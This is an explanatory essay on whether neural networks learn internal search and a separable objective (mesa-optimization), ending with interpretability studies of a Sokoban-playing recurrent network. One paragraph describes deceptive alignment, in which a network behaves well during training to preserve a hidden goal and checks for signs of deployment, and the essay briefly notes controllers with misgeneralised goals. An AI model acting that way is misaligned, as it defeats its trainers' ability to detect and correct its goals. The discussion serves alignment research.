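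The preference for simplicity could have several sources. A network of limited size has to use its weights efficiently. Designers may add penalties for complexity or make parts of the network share weights. Even without such measures, networks tend to fit simple functions to their data. Evolution has a further source of simplicity because DNA has far too little room to specify each connection in a brain. Gradient descent lacks that bottleneck because it sets every weight directly.

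John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, explains the preference by counting settings of the weights. If a policy depends on fewer weights, more of them are free to vary, so a larger share of all settings implements the policy and training is more likely to find it. Suppose that every weight that matters has to lie within a particular tenth of its range. A policy that depends on 100 weights then takes up a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of all settings, and one that depends on 120 weights is 10²⁰ times rarer.

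Ivan Vendrov disputed this in the comments. He argued that networks generalise because weight decay, a common addition to training, keeps the weights small, and that small weights need not amount to a short program. He also noted that engineers could shrink large language models only about twofold before performance fell sharply, and he thought this suggested that most of the weights were essential. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a policy could occupy a very large region with only half its directions free, and that, based on some mathematics he had, the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said such a result could change his mind.

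The disagreement matters for search because the maze program is short only when measured by the length of its code. Twenty lines are enough because a computer can run them in a loop. A network that cannot loop needs a separate layer, with its own weights, for each round of the search, which removes much of the saving.

### Conditions that help a search to form

A recurrent network avoids this problem because it can learn one round of search and run it many times with the same weights, storing intermediate results from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expect such networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, since stored results give them more time to finish a computation before they have to act.

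They also expect greater capacity to favour search, because larger networks can implement a wider range of algorithms. A lookup table, for example, can never search, however long it trains. But capacity also makes memorising easier. In the Markov chain experiments, networks kept the general method only when there were too many chains to encode, and a larger network could presumably memorise more of them. Extra capacity therefore favours search most clearly when the training data becomes more varied too.

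Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a search by small improvements. Part of a search may be useless alone, because candidates and a rule for scoring them only help together. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before the score improves. The example with x² hides this difficulty, because the first bit of search takes only one bit of training. If the network needed 2,000 bits of preparation before search helped, a finished search would still be well worth having with 1,000 instances, but training might never reach it, because the steps along the way wouldn't improve the score. A gradual path is conceivable, though. A maze solver that already rates the squares next to it might gain a little by looking two squares ahead, and then a little more by looking three.

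Two features of the task could also favour search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict people may need to model their planning, and could then use the same machinery to plan for itself. This might apply to any model trained on what people have written or done. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis argued that the world itself favours general search. Wentworth welcomed this as an important point he had left out. An agent often faces situations it cannot have memorised a response to, and if failure there is fatal, only agents that can work out an answer survive. Training favours search in the same way if examples seldom repeat and performance on unfamiliar ones counts towards the score.

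### Recursion on subgoals

Wentworth also makes a claim about what form the search will take. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves or does well on it. He thinks many people who doubt that networks learn to search have in mind a cruder process, which generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People usually plan a shopping trip one constraint at a time instead. Someone with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where she will be, then settles on the end of the day because she will need to take frozen food straight home. Each constraint rules out many plans, so she never has to consider them one by one.

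Planning with subgoals produces smaller problems of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for routes to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is also a route-finding problem, so the planner can solve it with the same procedure, as long as that procedure accepts a new destination.

Suppose a network is only ever trained to plan the route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A routine with Seattle built into it cannot plan the leg to Sacramento. The network would need a second routine for that leg, a third for the leg from Sacramento to Portland, and so on. A single routine that takes a start and a destination as inputs can plan all ten possible northbound legs between these five cities, so a preference for compact networks favours it over ten specialised routines. Training on one unchanging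 goal could thus produce a retargetable search, because the search has to change its own target many times on every run.

The inference works for planners that treat each leg as a separate problem. It is much weaker for A\*, although Wentworth uses A\* as an example. A\* would score every unfinished route against the same destination, Seattle, whichever intermediate cities it considered. Training could therefore build Seattle into the search permanently, just as the corner of the maze was built into the formula 7 − x − y. Vendrov added that recursion favours search only in recurrent networks, which can reuse the same weights for every subproblem. A transformer cannot do this within one forward pass.

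A general search also needs heuristics, or it will be too slow to be useful. If every new goal required its own heuristics, the network would have to store a separate set of rules for each one, and general search would lose its advantage. Wentworth gives two reasons why this would not happen. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is to ignore some constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. The estimate in the twelve-square maze came from ignoring the walls. Second, many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance is a fair guide on most road trips, whether the destination is Seattle or Sacramento, but a poor one in a city with a wide river and a single bridge, wherever the driver is going. Heuristics carry over in this way because constraints such as roads,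 time and money belong to the environment, and different goals tend to be limited by the same few.

This part of the argument persuaded Vendrov, who had earlier written a post arguing that gradient descent does not select for search inside networks. He called general methods for producing heuristics a strong reason to expect something like A\*, even though search uses computation on every run. Leon Lang, another commenter, pointed out that "ignore constraints" is not a clear instruction, because the planner must already understand a problem well enough to know which constraints it can drop. That understanding may require more computation than any other part of f(x).

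Wentworth's definition is also broader than Hubinger and colleagues'. Oliver Sourbut objected that it seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without weighing alternatives. The dead-end method for mazes is similar. A network could therefore have the ability Wentworth describes without being a mesa-optimizer under the three-part definition. Wentworth's argument from recursion gives a reason to expect replaceable goals in networks with this ability, whether or not they are mesa-optimizers, provided they solve subproblems by calling on the same procedure.

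### Which objective the search would have

If these arguments hold, search should become more common as developers train larger networks, with more memory, on more varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many specialised systems for narrow tasks, instead of one general system, might make mesa-optimization less likely. Wentworth expects that a network that has already learned many general heuristics could improve very quickly once it learns to search. He also expects such a network to have a reusable search module with an explicit objective, so developers might be able to replace a bad objective with a better one.

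None of these arguments shows when training will produce search, or how often. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time were not mesa-optimizers. He thought that OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, probably relied on many heuristics and little search. If so, the agents had a clear behavioural objective, winning, but no coherent mesa-objective.

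The arguments also leave open what the network searches for. In the diversity model, x measures how much the network searches, and no term represents the objective. Hubinger's example in the interview is a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. As with the corner and the exit, a search for the arrow and a search for the end supply the same useful bits on every training maze, so the diversity model cannot favour either. The compression argument does favour shorter objectives, so it would favour the arrow if "green" is easier to represent than "the end of the maze". Recursion gives the search an input for a goal and supplies it with one subgoal after another, but it does not determine the final goal from which they all derive.

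Moving the arrow away from the end in some training mazes would normally eliminate a search for arrows. Hubinger described a possible exception, which he and his co-authors call deceptive alignment. A network that aims for arrows might also model its own training well enough to predict that going to a misplaced arrow would change its weights. It would then go to the end of each maze for as long as training lasted, to preserve its chance of reaching arrows later. Designers could try to imitate real use, but they would have to produce every sign of it that the network might check for, and some signs are far easier to check than to produce. Hubinger's example, borrowed from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had found. A network could verify the factors with one multiplication, but its trainers could not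 supply them.

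## The case that training favours heuristics or control

The arguments for search cover how much description and training a search needs, but mostly leave out the computation needed to run it. The diversity model includes this computation only as an upper limit on x. Some critics argue that heuristics may make better use of the fixed amount of computation a network has for each decision. Others doubt that pursuing a goal requires search, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing options.

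### A fixed budget of computation

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that human programmers tend to want the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time costs far more than the computer's. With no limit on running time, that program is usually a search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Hardly any sorting program is shorter, but bogosort needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten cards, whereas inserting the cards one at a time into a sorted row takes at most 45 comparisons.

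Training a network reverses these priorities. The designers fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Vendrov's example allows 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation used for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov thinks the result may well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else that people have no good intuitions for.

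A budget like this weakens the maze example behind the compression argument. The breadth-first program was about 200 times shorter than the list of turns for a route with a million junctions. But it works outwards from the start one square at a time, so it needs at least a million rounds to find the exit, and a network with 50 steps could run about 50. Following the list takes one lookup per junction. Exhaustive search in chess would also soon exceed the budget if judging a position took a million operations. Vendrov's budget would then cover 5,000 positions, but 30 options per move give 27,000 positions after three moves.

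Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected a penalty on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, because training would then work out useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving that work to the network when it runs. They also conjectured, speculatively, that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. But a fixed budget differs somewhat from a penalty, because a network with 50 layers gains nothing by leaving 20 of them idle. The budget rules out searches that do not fit, but any other search only has to beat the alternative uses of the same layers.

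Search is harder to fit into a transformer, because a transformer cannot loop within a forward pass. *Searching for Search* points out that if a search needs an evaluation function at several stages, training has to build a separate copy for each. The post also cites signs that transformers arrive at candidate answers in early layers and refine them in later ones. A search suited to this design might alternate between revising a tentative answer and identifying the constraints it breaks, which would not much resemble searching a tree of moves.

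*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who has instincts built by years of careful analysis but hardly any time to analyse. The post predicts that transformers will use a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, and that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard algorithms for it. One commenter objected that this seemed inconsistent with the post's claim that networks can do many things at once in the same layer, since a network could then perhaps hold a copy of a general search in every layer. The reply was that repeated copies still seemed a poor use of space, though with great uncertainty, and that finding a standard knapsack algorithm in a network would change the replier's view considerably.

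Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes with random layouts. Heuristics offer no shortcut there, so search takes little or no extra computation, and even a mild preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. A network that learns to solve random mazes by search is therefore consistent with both Vendrov's view and Wentworth's, and is weak evidence about tasks where heuristics do well.

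### Small weights and short programs

Vendrov's argument also needs the premise that gradient descent does not strongly prefer short programs. He had said that an equivalence between small weights and short programs could change his mind. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved one for transformers that apply the same layer in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision:

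$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The left side is the smallest total size of the weights in any such network that computes f, measured in units of the precision δ. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows. If the formula held exactly for the maze example, the 5,000-bit search would need a total of about 400 and the million-bit list about 50,000, so a preference for small weights would strongly favour the search.

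However, the proof sets no limit on how long the network can loop, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which was Vendrov's main objection to it. Musat also describes a result by Jacot (2025) about ResNets, a type of network without loops. In a ResNet, the smallest possible weights correspond to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the function. A circuit needs a new copy of every step it repeats, so its size reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. If Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture about circuits is right, the same preference for small weights may therefore favour search in a network that can loop and disfavour it in one that cannot.

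Both results concern the best possible weights, which training may never reach. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find one. Ordinary training rewards such solutions less, because it mainly maximises fit to the data, while a description-length objective also counts the length of the model, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains. On this premise, Vendrov's case is still stronger than the opposing one for transformers within a single forward pass, but it is much weaker for looped networks.

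### Two meanings of "search"

Wentworth answered the argument that search takes too much computation by saying that advanced methods spend relatively little effort listing actions and evaluating their consequences, which he called "brute force search". Suppose a plan has ten parts with ten options each. There are ten billion complete plans, but if the parts barely affect one another, a planner can settle each part separately and consider only 100 options. Leon Lang asked whether solving the parts would still require generating candidates. Wentworth replied that generating them is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is making it small.

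A planner that considers 100 options might fit inside a network's budget, but Vendrov would hardly call it search. He defines search as a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth instead defines search by whether a process can plan for a wide range of goals, regardless of how many candidates it considers, so the two definitions classify some procedures differently.

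| Procedure | Evaluates many candidates (Vendrov) | Accepts many goals and returns a plan (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|
| A\* on a large map | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a trip by its constraints | Hardly | Yes |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by fixed steps | No | Yes, as Vendrov reads the definition |
| A list of memorised answers | No | No |

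Much of the dispute between Vendrov and Wentworth comes from using "search" in two senses. Vendrov argues that networks will not compare large numbers of options, and Wentworth agrees that doing so is wasteful. Wentworth argues that networks will learn to solve problems in general, and little in Vendrov's argument about efficiency rules that out.

Neither of them quite addresses the three-part definition of an optimizer. The definition requires an optimizer to compare candidates by a represented objective, but sets no minimum number of candidates. A network that compares three well-chosen plans would be a mesa-optimizer, even though Vendrov would place it near the heuristic end of his scale. The running-cost argument does make it likely that any search in a network of fixed depth is short and relies on heuristics for most of its quality.

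### Whether heuristics are enough

In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the chapter with the diversity model, one commenter claimed that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance, even if adding a hand-written search would improve the result further. The commenter's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which is still a strong player without its tree search. A co-author of the paper replied that without the search, AlphaZero plays chess at about the level of an International Master, well short of superhuman. The co-author also suspected that AlphaZero's network already does some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program.

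The commenter then predicted that even if a network does carry out something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way might not, because it would have room for enough heuristics. In the paper, Hubinger and colleagues had instead expected greater capacity to make search more likely.

Another commenter described a game in which heuristics seem not to help. It starts with a string of text. On each turn, the player adds an A or a B, and the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit of the result is 1. In the one-player version, each sequence of moves wins about half the time, and no known rule of thumb does better. But a player who can compute the hashes and tries ten sequences in advance has about a 99.9% chance of finding a winning one.

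The sceptic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic". This concedes a lot, because the claim is hard to test without one. The game is still an extreme case. Its designer deliberately removed every regularity, whereas most tasks that people care about are full of them. The player can also predict the outcome of each move perfectly. The sceptic had pointed out that search generalises well only if the system can work out which options it has, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero gets the rules of the game from its designers, but a network that has to learn its own predictions may search accurately through a mistaken model.

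Toward the end of the exchange, the sceptic described a third possibility: a system with broad abilities that does not divide into an objective and a capacity for pursuing it. People may be like this. Someone who wants a family may come to prefer a life of public service, and it is hard to name one goal that explains both. If trained networks are like this too, there may be no single mesa-objective to find. The sceptic did not think this would necessarily make them safer. A system that can change its objective could be more dangerous than one with a stable objective.

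### Steering along a single path

Vendrov restricted his argument to search and left open that gradient descent might produce goal-directed systems of another kind. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) had described that kind in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A *selection* process generates an option, evaluates it, and tries again. Only its final choice counts, so a bad option wastes time but does no other harm. A *control* process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, repeatedly reading its sensors and adjusting its course, and each adjustment affects where it can go next.

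A heating controller is simpler still. It can set its power u in proportion to the gap between the target temperature T\* and the measured temperature T:

$$u = k\,(T^* - T)$$

The controller considers no alternatives, but its objective is explicit and can be replaced by turning the dial. The search that scored squares by 7 − x − y compared options, but nothing could replace its target. So search and a separable objective can each occur without the other. Hubinger and colleagues left room for both cases in a footnote, where they doubted that search was necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

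Demski thinks the definition of an optimizer excludes too much. It reasonably leaves out bottle caps, but it also leaves out plants, which reach complicated goals in complicated surroundings without representing those goals anywhere. A guided missile would fail the test too, even though it may model where its target is going and calculate its course from a formula. A chess program, by contrast, is a controller with a selection process inside. Each move it plays counts, and it chooses the move by comparing many. Demski calls this the best-known way to build a powerful controller, but suspects that systems become agent-like well before they have a selection process inside.

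In the twelve-square maze, a controller that doesn't search can get stuck or take a longer route. If it only makes moves that bring it closer to the exit, it goes right from b2 to c2 and d2, then stops one wall away from the exit because every remaining move would take it further away. The same rule would work in an open room. A controller that sets off to the right and follows the right-hand wall does better, reaching the exit in 17 moves after walking into the dead end and back out. The A\* search needed only five moves because it explored the dead end in its model before moving.

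*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) compares two ways to find the heaviest rock in a pile that does not outweigh a reference rock. One can compare the rocks on a balance, or weigh them all once and search a spreadsheet of the weights. The search procedure can be the same in both cases. The spreadsheet takes more work at first and may contain errors, but it also answers later questions about the rocks. Wentworth therefore expects internal models to be useful when a system does not know in advance which task it will face. This suggests that training on one fixed goal with quick, reliable feedback favours control, while training on changing goals favours search over an internal model.

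One system can also use both selection and control, at different levels. Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, contrasts a student who wants to run a large company and must choose among career plans with a chief executive who mostly keeps the company on a steady course. Ngo suggests that steering also guides the student's choice, even though the choice seems to come first. People choose the plans that fit their idea of who they are, he suggests, and keeping to this idea is itself a kind of steering. A commenter objected that even the student is controlling, because only one career will happen, and said that a dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach pick the best is closer to selection. Demski also ended his post still somewhat confused about where the line runs, so researchers do not yet have a sharp test for control in a network.

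A controller can be just as misaligned as a search. Barnett's lunar lander, which steers towards red ground, is a controller with the wrong goal. Demski thought that such systems might cause severe harm without explicitly planning a betrayal. Vendrov had the impression that, at a given level of ability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to generalise catastrophically, but he was unsure.

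### Direct and amortised optimization

Selection and control differ in how a system deals with its options. Another distinction concerns when the optimization takes place. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge borrows it from statistics. A direct optimizer works out the best action a afresh for each situation s. An amortised optimizer learns a function f from many situations and their solutions, and then applies that function to new situations. For choices of action, the two can be written as

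$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

U scores actions, φ is the function's weights, and L measures how far the function's output is from a known solution aᵢ. When no solutions are known, as in most reinforcement learning, training has to estimate from rewards how the function should change.

Amortised optimization is called "amortised" because it spreads the compute used in training over many decisions. If direct optimization takes 1,000 units of compute per decision, and a learned function takes a million units to train and one unit to use, the function uses less compute in total after about 1,000 decisions. A widely used model makes far more decisions than that. In the diversity model, tuning represents amortised optimization and x represents direct optimization.

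Millidge expects direct and amortised optimizers to fail differently. A direct optimizer with enough computation can do things unlike anything it did before. A chess program with a tree search needs only the rules and time, whereas an amortised player needs millions of games and can be trusted only as far as its learned function generalises. For current networks, that is a limited distance from the training data. Millidge concludes that amortised systems are probably much safer overall and less prone to sudden jumps in ability, though the lunar lander example shows that they can still be unsafe.

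Few systems rely only on search or only on learned heuristics. AlphaGo ran a tree search guided by learned functions that proposed moves and judged positions. People act mostly on habit but can plan when a problem is new and matters to them. Millidge's best guess was that advanced AI would be a similar mixture, mostly amortised.

In this vocabulary, mesa-optimization happens when amortised training produces a direct optimizer inside the learned function, because solving the problem afresh is the best way to give the right answer. Millidge thought a powerful optimizer would be difficult to fit within one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers and no loops or branching, though a weaker one might be possible. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cited an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2022) in which a 12-layer transformer learned from examples in its prompt about as well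 as a small network trained on them with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot carry out 5,000 steps in a row, so the transformer must have reached similar answers by another method, but its performance alone does not show whether that was a faster search or learned shortcuts.

An optimizer could also form across many forward passes, if earlier passes leave information for later ones to use. A language model passes information along this way whenever it reads its own output, and a scratchpad gives it more room to store that information. The 50-step limit then doesn't apply to the system as a whole, so the argument based on the compute needed to run search is much weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

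### Whether to look for search at all

If networks mix all these methods, whether they search may be a poor question. In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Rubi Hudson (2024) tried to define search precisely enough to guide experiments, and concluded that this could not be done usefully. Some search methods generate whole options and discard the bad ones, others improve a single option step by step, and others start with every option and repeatedly halve the set. Options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Hudson judged a definition that covered all of these useless for finding search in a network, while a narrower one might miss the form that the network uses.

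Hudson also argued that a forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. On this view, selection and control are just different collections of heuristics. This goes too far, because a search with limited depth is weaker but is still a search. A chess program that looks exactly three moves ahead also has a fixed limit, and it still compares moves by their consequences.

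Hudson's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that finding search may reveal little about a network's overall goal. Researchers look for search largely because they hope to find the goal behind it, and perhaps to replace that goal. But if most searches in networks serve no consistent objective, finding one would only show how the network makes some of its choices. Hudson thought looking for search might not be worthwhile, and proposed looking for smaller steps such as evaluating, comparing or modifying an option. Each of these is easier to define, and finding several together would be good evidence of search. Researchers could likewise look separately for each part of the three-part definition of an optimizer.

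### The points in dispute

The two camps disagree on four matters, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

1. *Whether training produces search.* Hubinger and colleagues and Wentworth expect it to become more common as networks grow and tasks become more varied. Vendrov expects it chiefly where heuristics have little to exploit, and the sceptic under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thought that larger networks might need it less. The relevant evidence comes from networks whose designers did not build in a planner.
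2. *Whether search decides behaviour.* A network might search and still act on heuristics most of the time. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* treats this as the normal case, with search as one part of how a system reaches its outputs. To find out which part decides, researchers need situations where search and heuristics recommend different actions.
3. *Whether the search has a separable objective.* Wentworth expects a reusable search that takes its goal as an input. Hudson and the sceptic expect many networks to have no single goal that anyone could isolate. If Wentworth is right, changing the goal alone should redirect the network.
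4. *Whether any of this holds for language models.* Small networks trained on puzzles have one clear task and often a loop. A language model has an enormous range of tasks, which favours search, and a fixed number of layers per forward pass, which favours heuristics. When it writes out its reasoning, it gains the extra steps that a single pass lacks, and the search may then take place partly in the text.

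## Whether training without a planner produces one: the Sokoban network

Testing whether training produces search requires a network without a built-in planner. One of the most closely studied examples is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Its designers gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. Researchers first noticed that it behaved like a planner, then found its plans in its activations, and later traced much of the planning to particular weights. Some of them concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

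### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a small warehouse and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The networks train on about 900,000 levels and are then tested on new ones.

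In the version that researchers have taken apart in most detail, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. A level solved in T steps therefore earns

$$4 \times 1 + 10 - 0.1\,T = 14 - 0.1\,T$$

The median solution in the training set takes 30 steps and earns 11 points. The original experiments in 2019 charged only 0.01 per step.

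The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times, or three "ticks", before each move, which makes nine rounds of computation per move. The network keeps the numbers in its channels from one move to the next, and a final block turns them into a choice of direction. The whole network has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2.

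This design has the loop and the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search, and its grid of channels matches the board. But no part of the design lists moves, predicts their results or compares them. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, so the agent had no explicit model of the game to plan with.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the network. The researchers tested whether it behaved like a planner, without examining its internal workings. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for I2A, which simulates possible futures before acting, and 57% for ATreeC, a relative of the TreeQN agent that has tree search built into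 its structure. To test whether the agent used extra time well, the researchers blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start, so that it processed the same picture repeatedly. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

One result from Guez and colleagues bears on whether larger networks need search less. They trained DRC(3,3) and a smaller version, DRC(1,1), on only 10,000 levels. The large network's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and the small network's was 33.5 points lower. The large network evidently did not use its extra capacity to memorise levels. But it also did about three times as much computation, so the comparison does not separate the effects of size and computation time.

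DeepMind did not release the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a replica at the research organisation FAR.AI and published it. They noticed that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, so training should eliminate the habit unless it brings a benefit. Four extra steps lose 0.4 points, while getting a box stuck in a corner forfeits at least 11, one for the box and ten for the level. A four-step circle is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing the level by about four percentage points.

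Several experiments suggest that the agent gains computing time by walking in circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they instead stopped the agent just before a circle and made it wait for as many steps as the circle would have taken, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. And when they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, the agent replaced much of its circling with standing still. The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with six steps of waiting, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without the wait, which could block the rest of the solution.

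*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing the replica, already called it a mesa-optimizer. A reader asked what showed that the network spent the extra time on search. The network might instead use that time to compute more elaborate features of the current position, as a deeper network without a loop would. The behaviour fits both explanations. For example, the dead-end method for mazes also needs more rounds on larger mazes, even though it never compares two routes.

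### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) that they had trained. They used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if ever. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, so the network had computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions formed trails of arrows from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate during extra ticks before the agent's first move.

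To check that the agent acts on these trails, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and a square at the start of the long route pointed along it. When they made this change in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size led it to take the long route in 27.8% of attempts when walking and 4.1% when pushing a box.

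Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on difficult standard levels, changing the plan only on the square where the box stood. On average, the box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted any case where at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously jamming the box. The network often resisted pushes that would trap a box against a wall. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which it could not have done by following a memorised route.

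These experiments establish that the network has a plan, improves it and acts on it. They offer less evidence that the network chooses the plan by comparing it with others. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which the network replaced a straight route to a target with a longer one because a wall was in the way, and others in which it swapped the targets of two boxes. They also saw trails growing from boxes and targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. But these were selected examples, and a rule that repairs faulty trails might produce similar behavior.

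Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average over three runs. They did best on the probes and missed that plans grow from both ends.

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023), at FAR.AI, suggested that the network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of how good they were, and that probes might detect both. In the 2024 paper, which he co-authored, a probe for a plan's value failed. The benefit of extra time also did not track the number of positions that A\* had to examine on the same level. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best.

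### How the network builds a plan

Much of the same team reached a different conclusion a year later by studying the weights directly. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues labelled all 96 channels in the network's three layers. They found that 59 of the channels hold parts of a plan, and called these path channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Twenty path channels hold pushes, ten hold the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the targets, eight carry the next move to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

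Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and the later push then moves into a short-term channel.

The weights that read the board start a plan by placing a short piece of trail beside each box, leading away from it, and another beside each target, leading towards it. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen the trails at both ends, adding one square each time a layer runs, usually straight on and more weakly round a corner. In the simplified board below, the box stands on the leftmost arrow, T is the target, and # is a wall. Each arrow shows which way the agent will push the box from that square.

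```
  at first       next           then
  . . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
  . > . . .      . > > . v      . > > > v
  . # # # v      . # # # v      . # # # v
  . # # # T      . # # # T      . # # # T
```

The trail from the box grows forwards and the trail from the target grows backwards until they meet. In the real network, the trails also grow in other directions and on several layers at once. Walls and targets add negative numbers that stop the growth. The extension kernels act as a simple model of the game, because they encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right.

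The same kernels also remove failed trails. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a large level where the trail growing back from the target reached a fork. It went straight on, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. The second wall produced a negative number, which the extension kernels passed back along the trail square by square, just as they had passed positive numbers forward. The trail weakened back to the fork, and the other branch grew and met the trail from the box. When they made the negative numbers at the second wall positive, the failed trail survived and the network drew a route through the wall.

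Another mechanism selects one direction when several are possible. If a box could go either down or right, both directions are active on its square at first. In the short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, so a small initial lead grows until only one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, and only the route that began downwards stayed active. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels are not involved in this competition, so a push planned for later does not compete with the next one.

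Once the box has a route, other channels compute where the agent must stand to push it and how to get there. The network then reads off the move for the agent's current square.

### Testing the account

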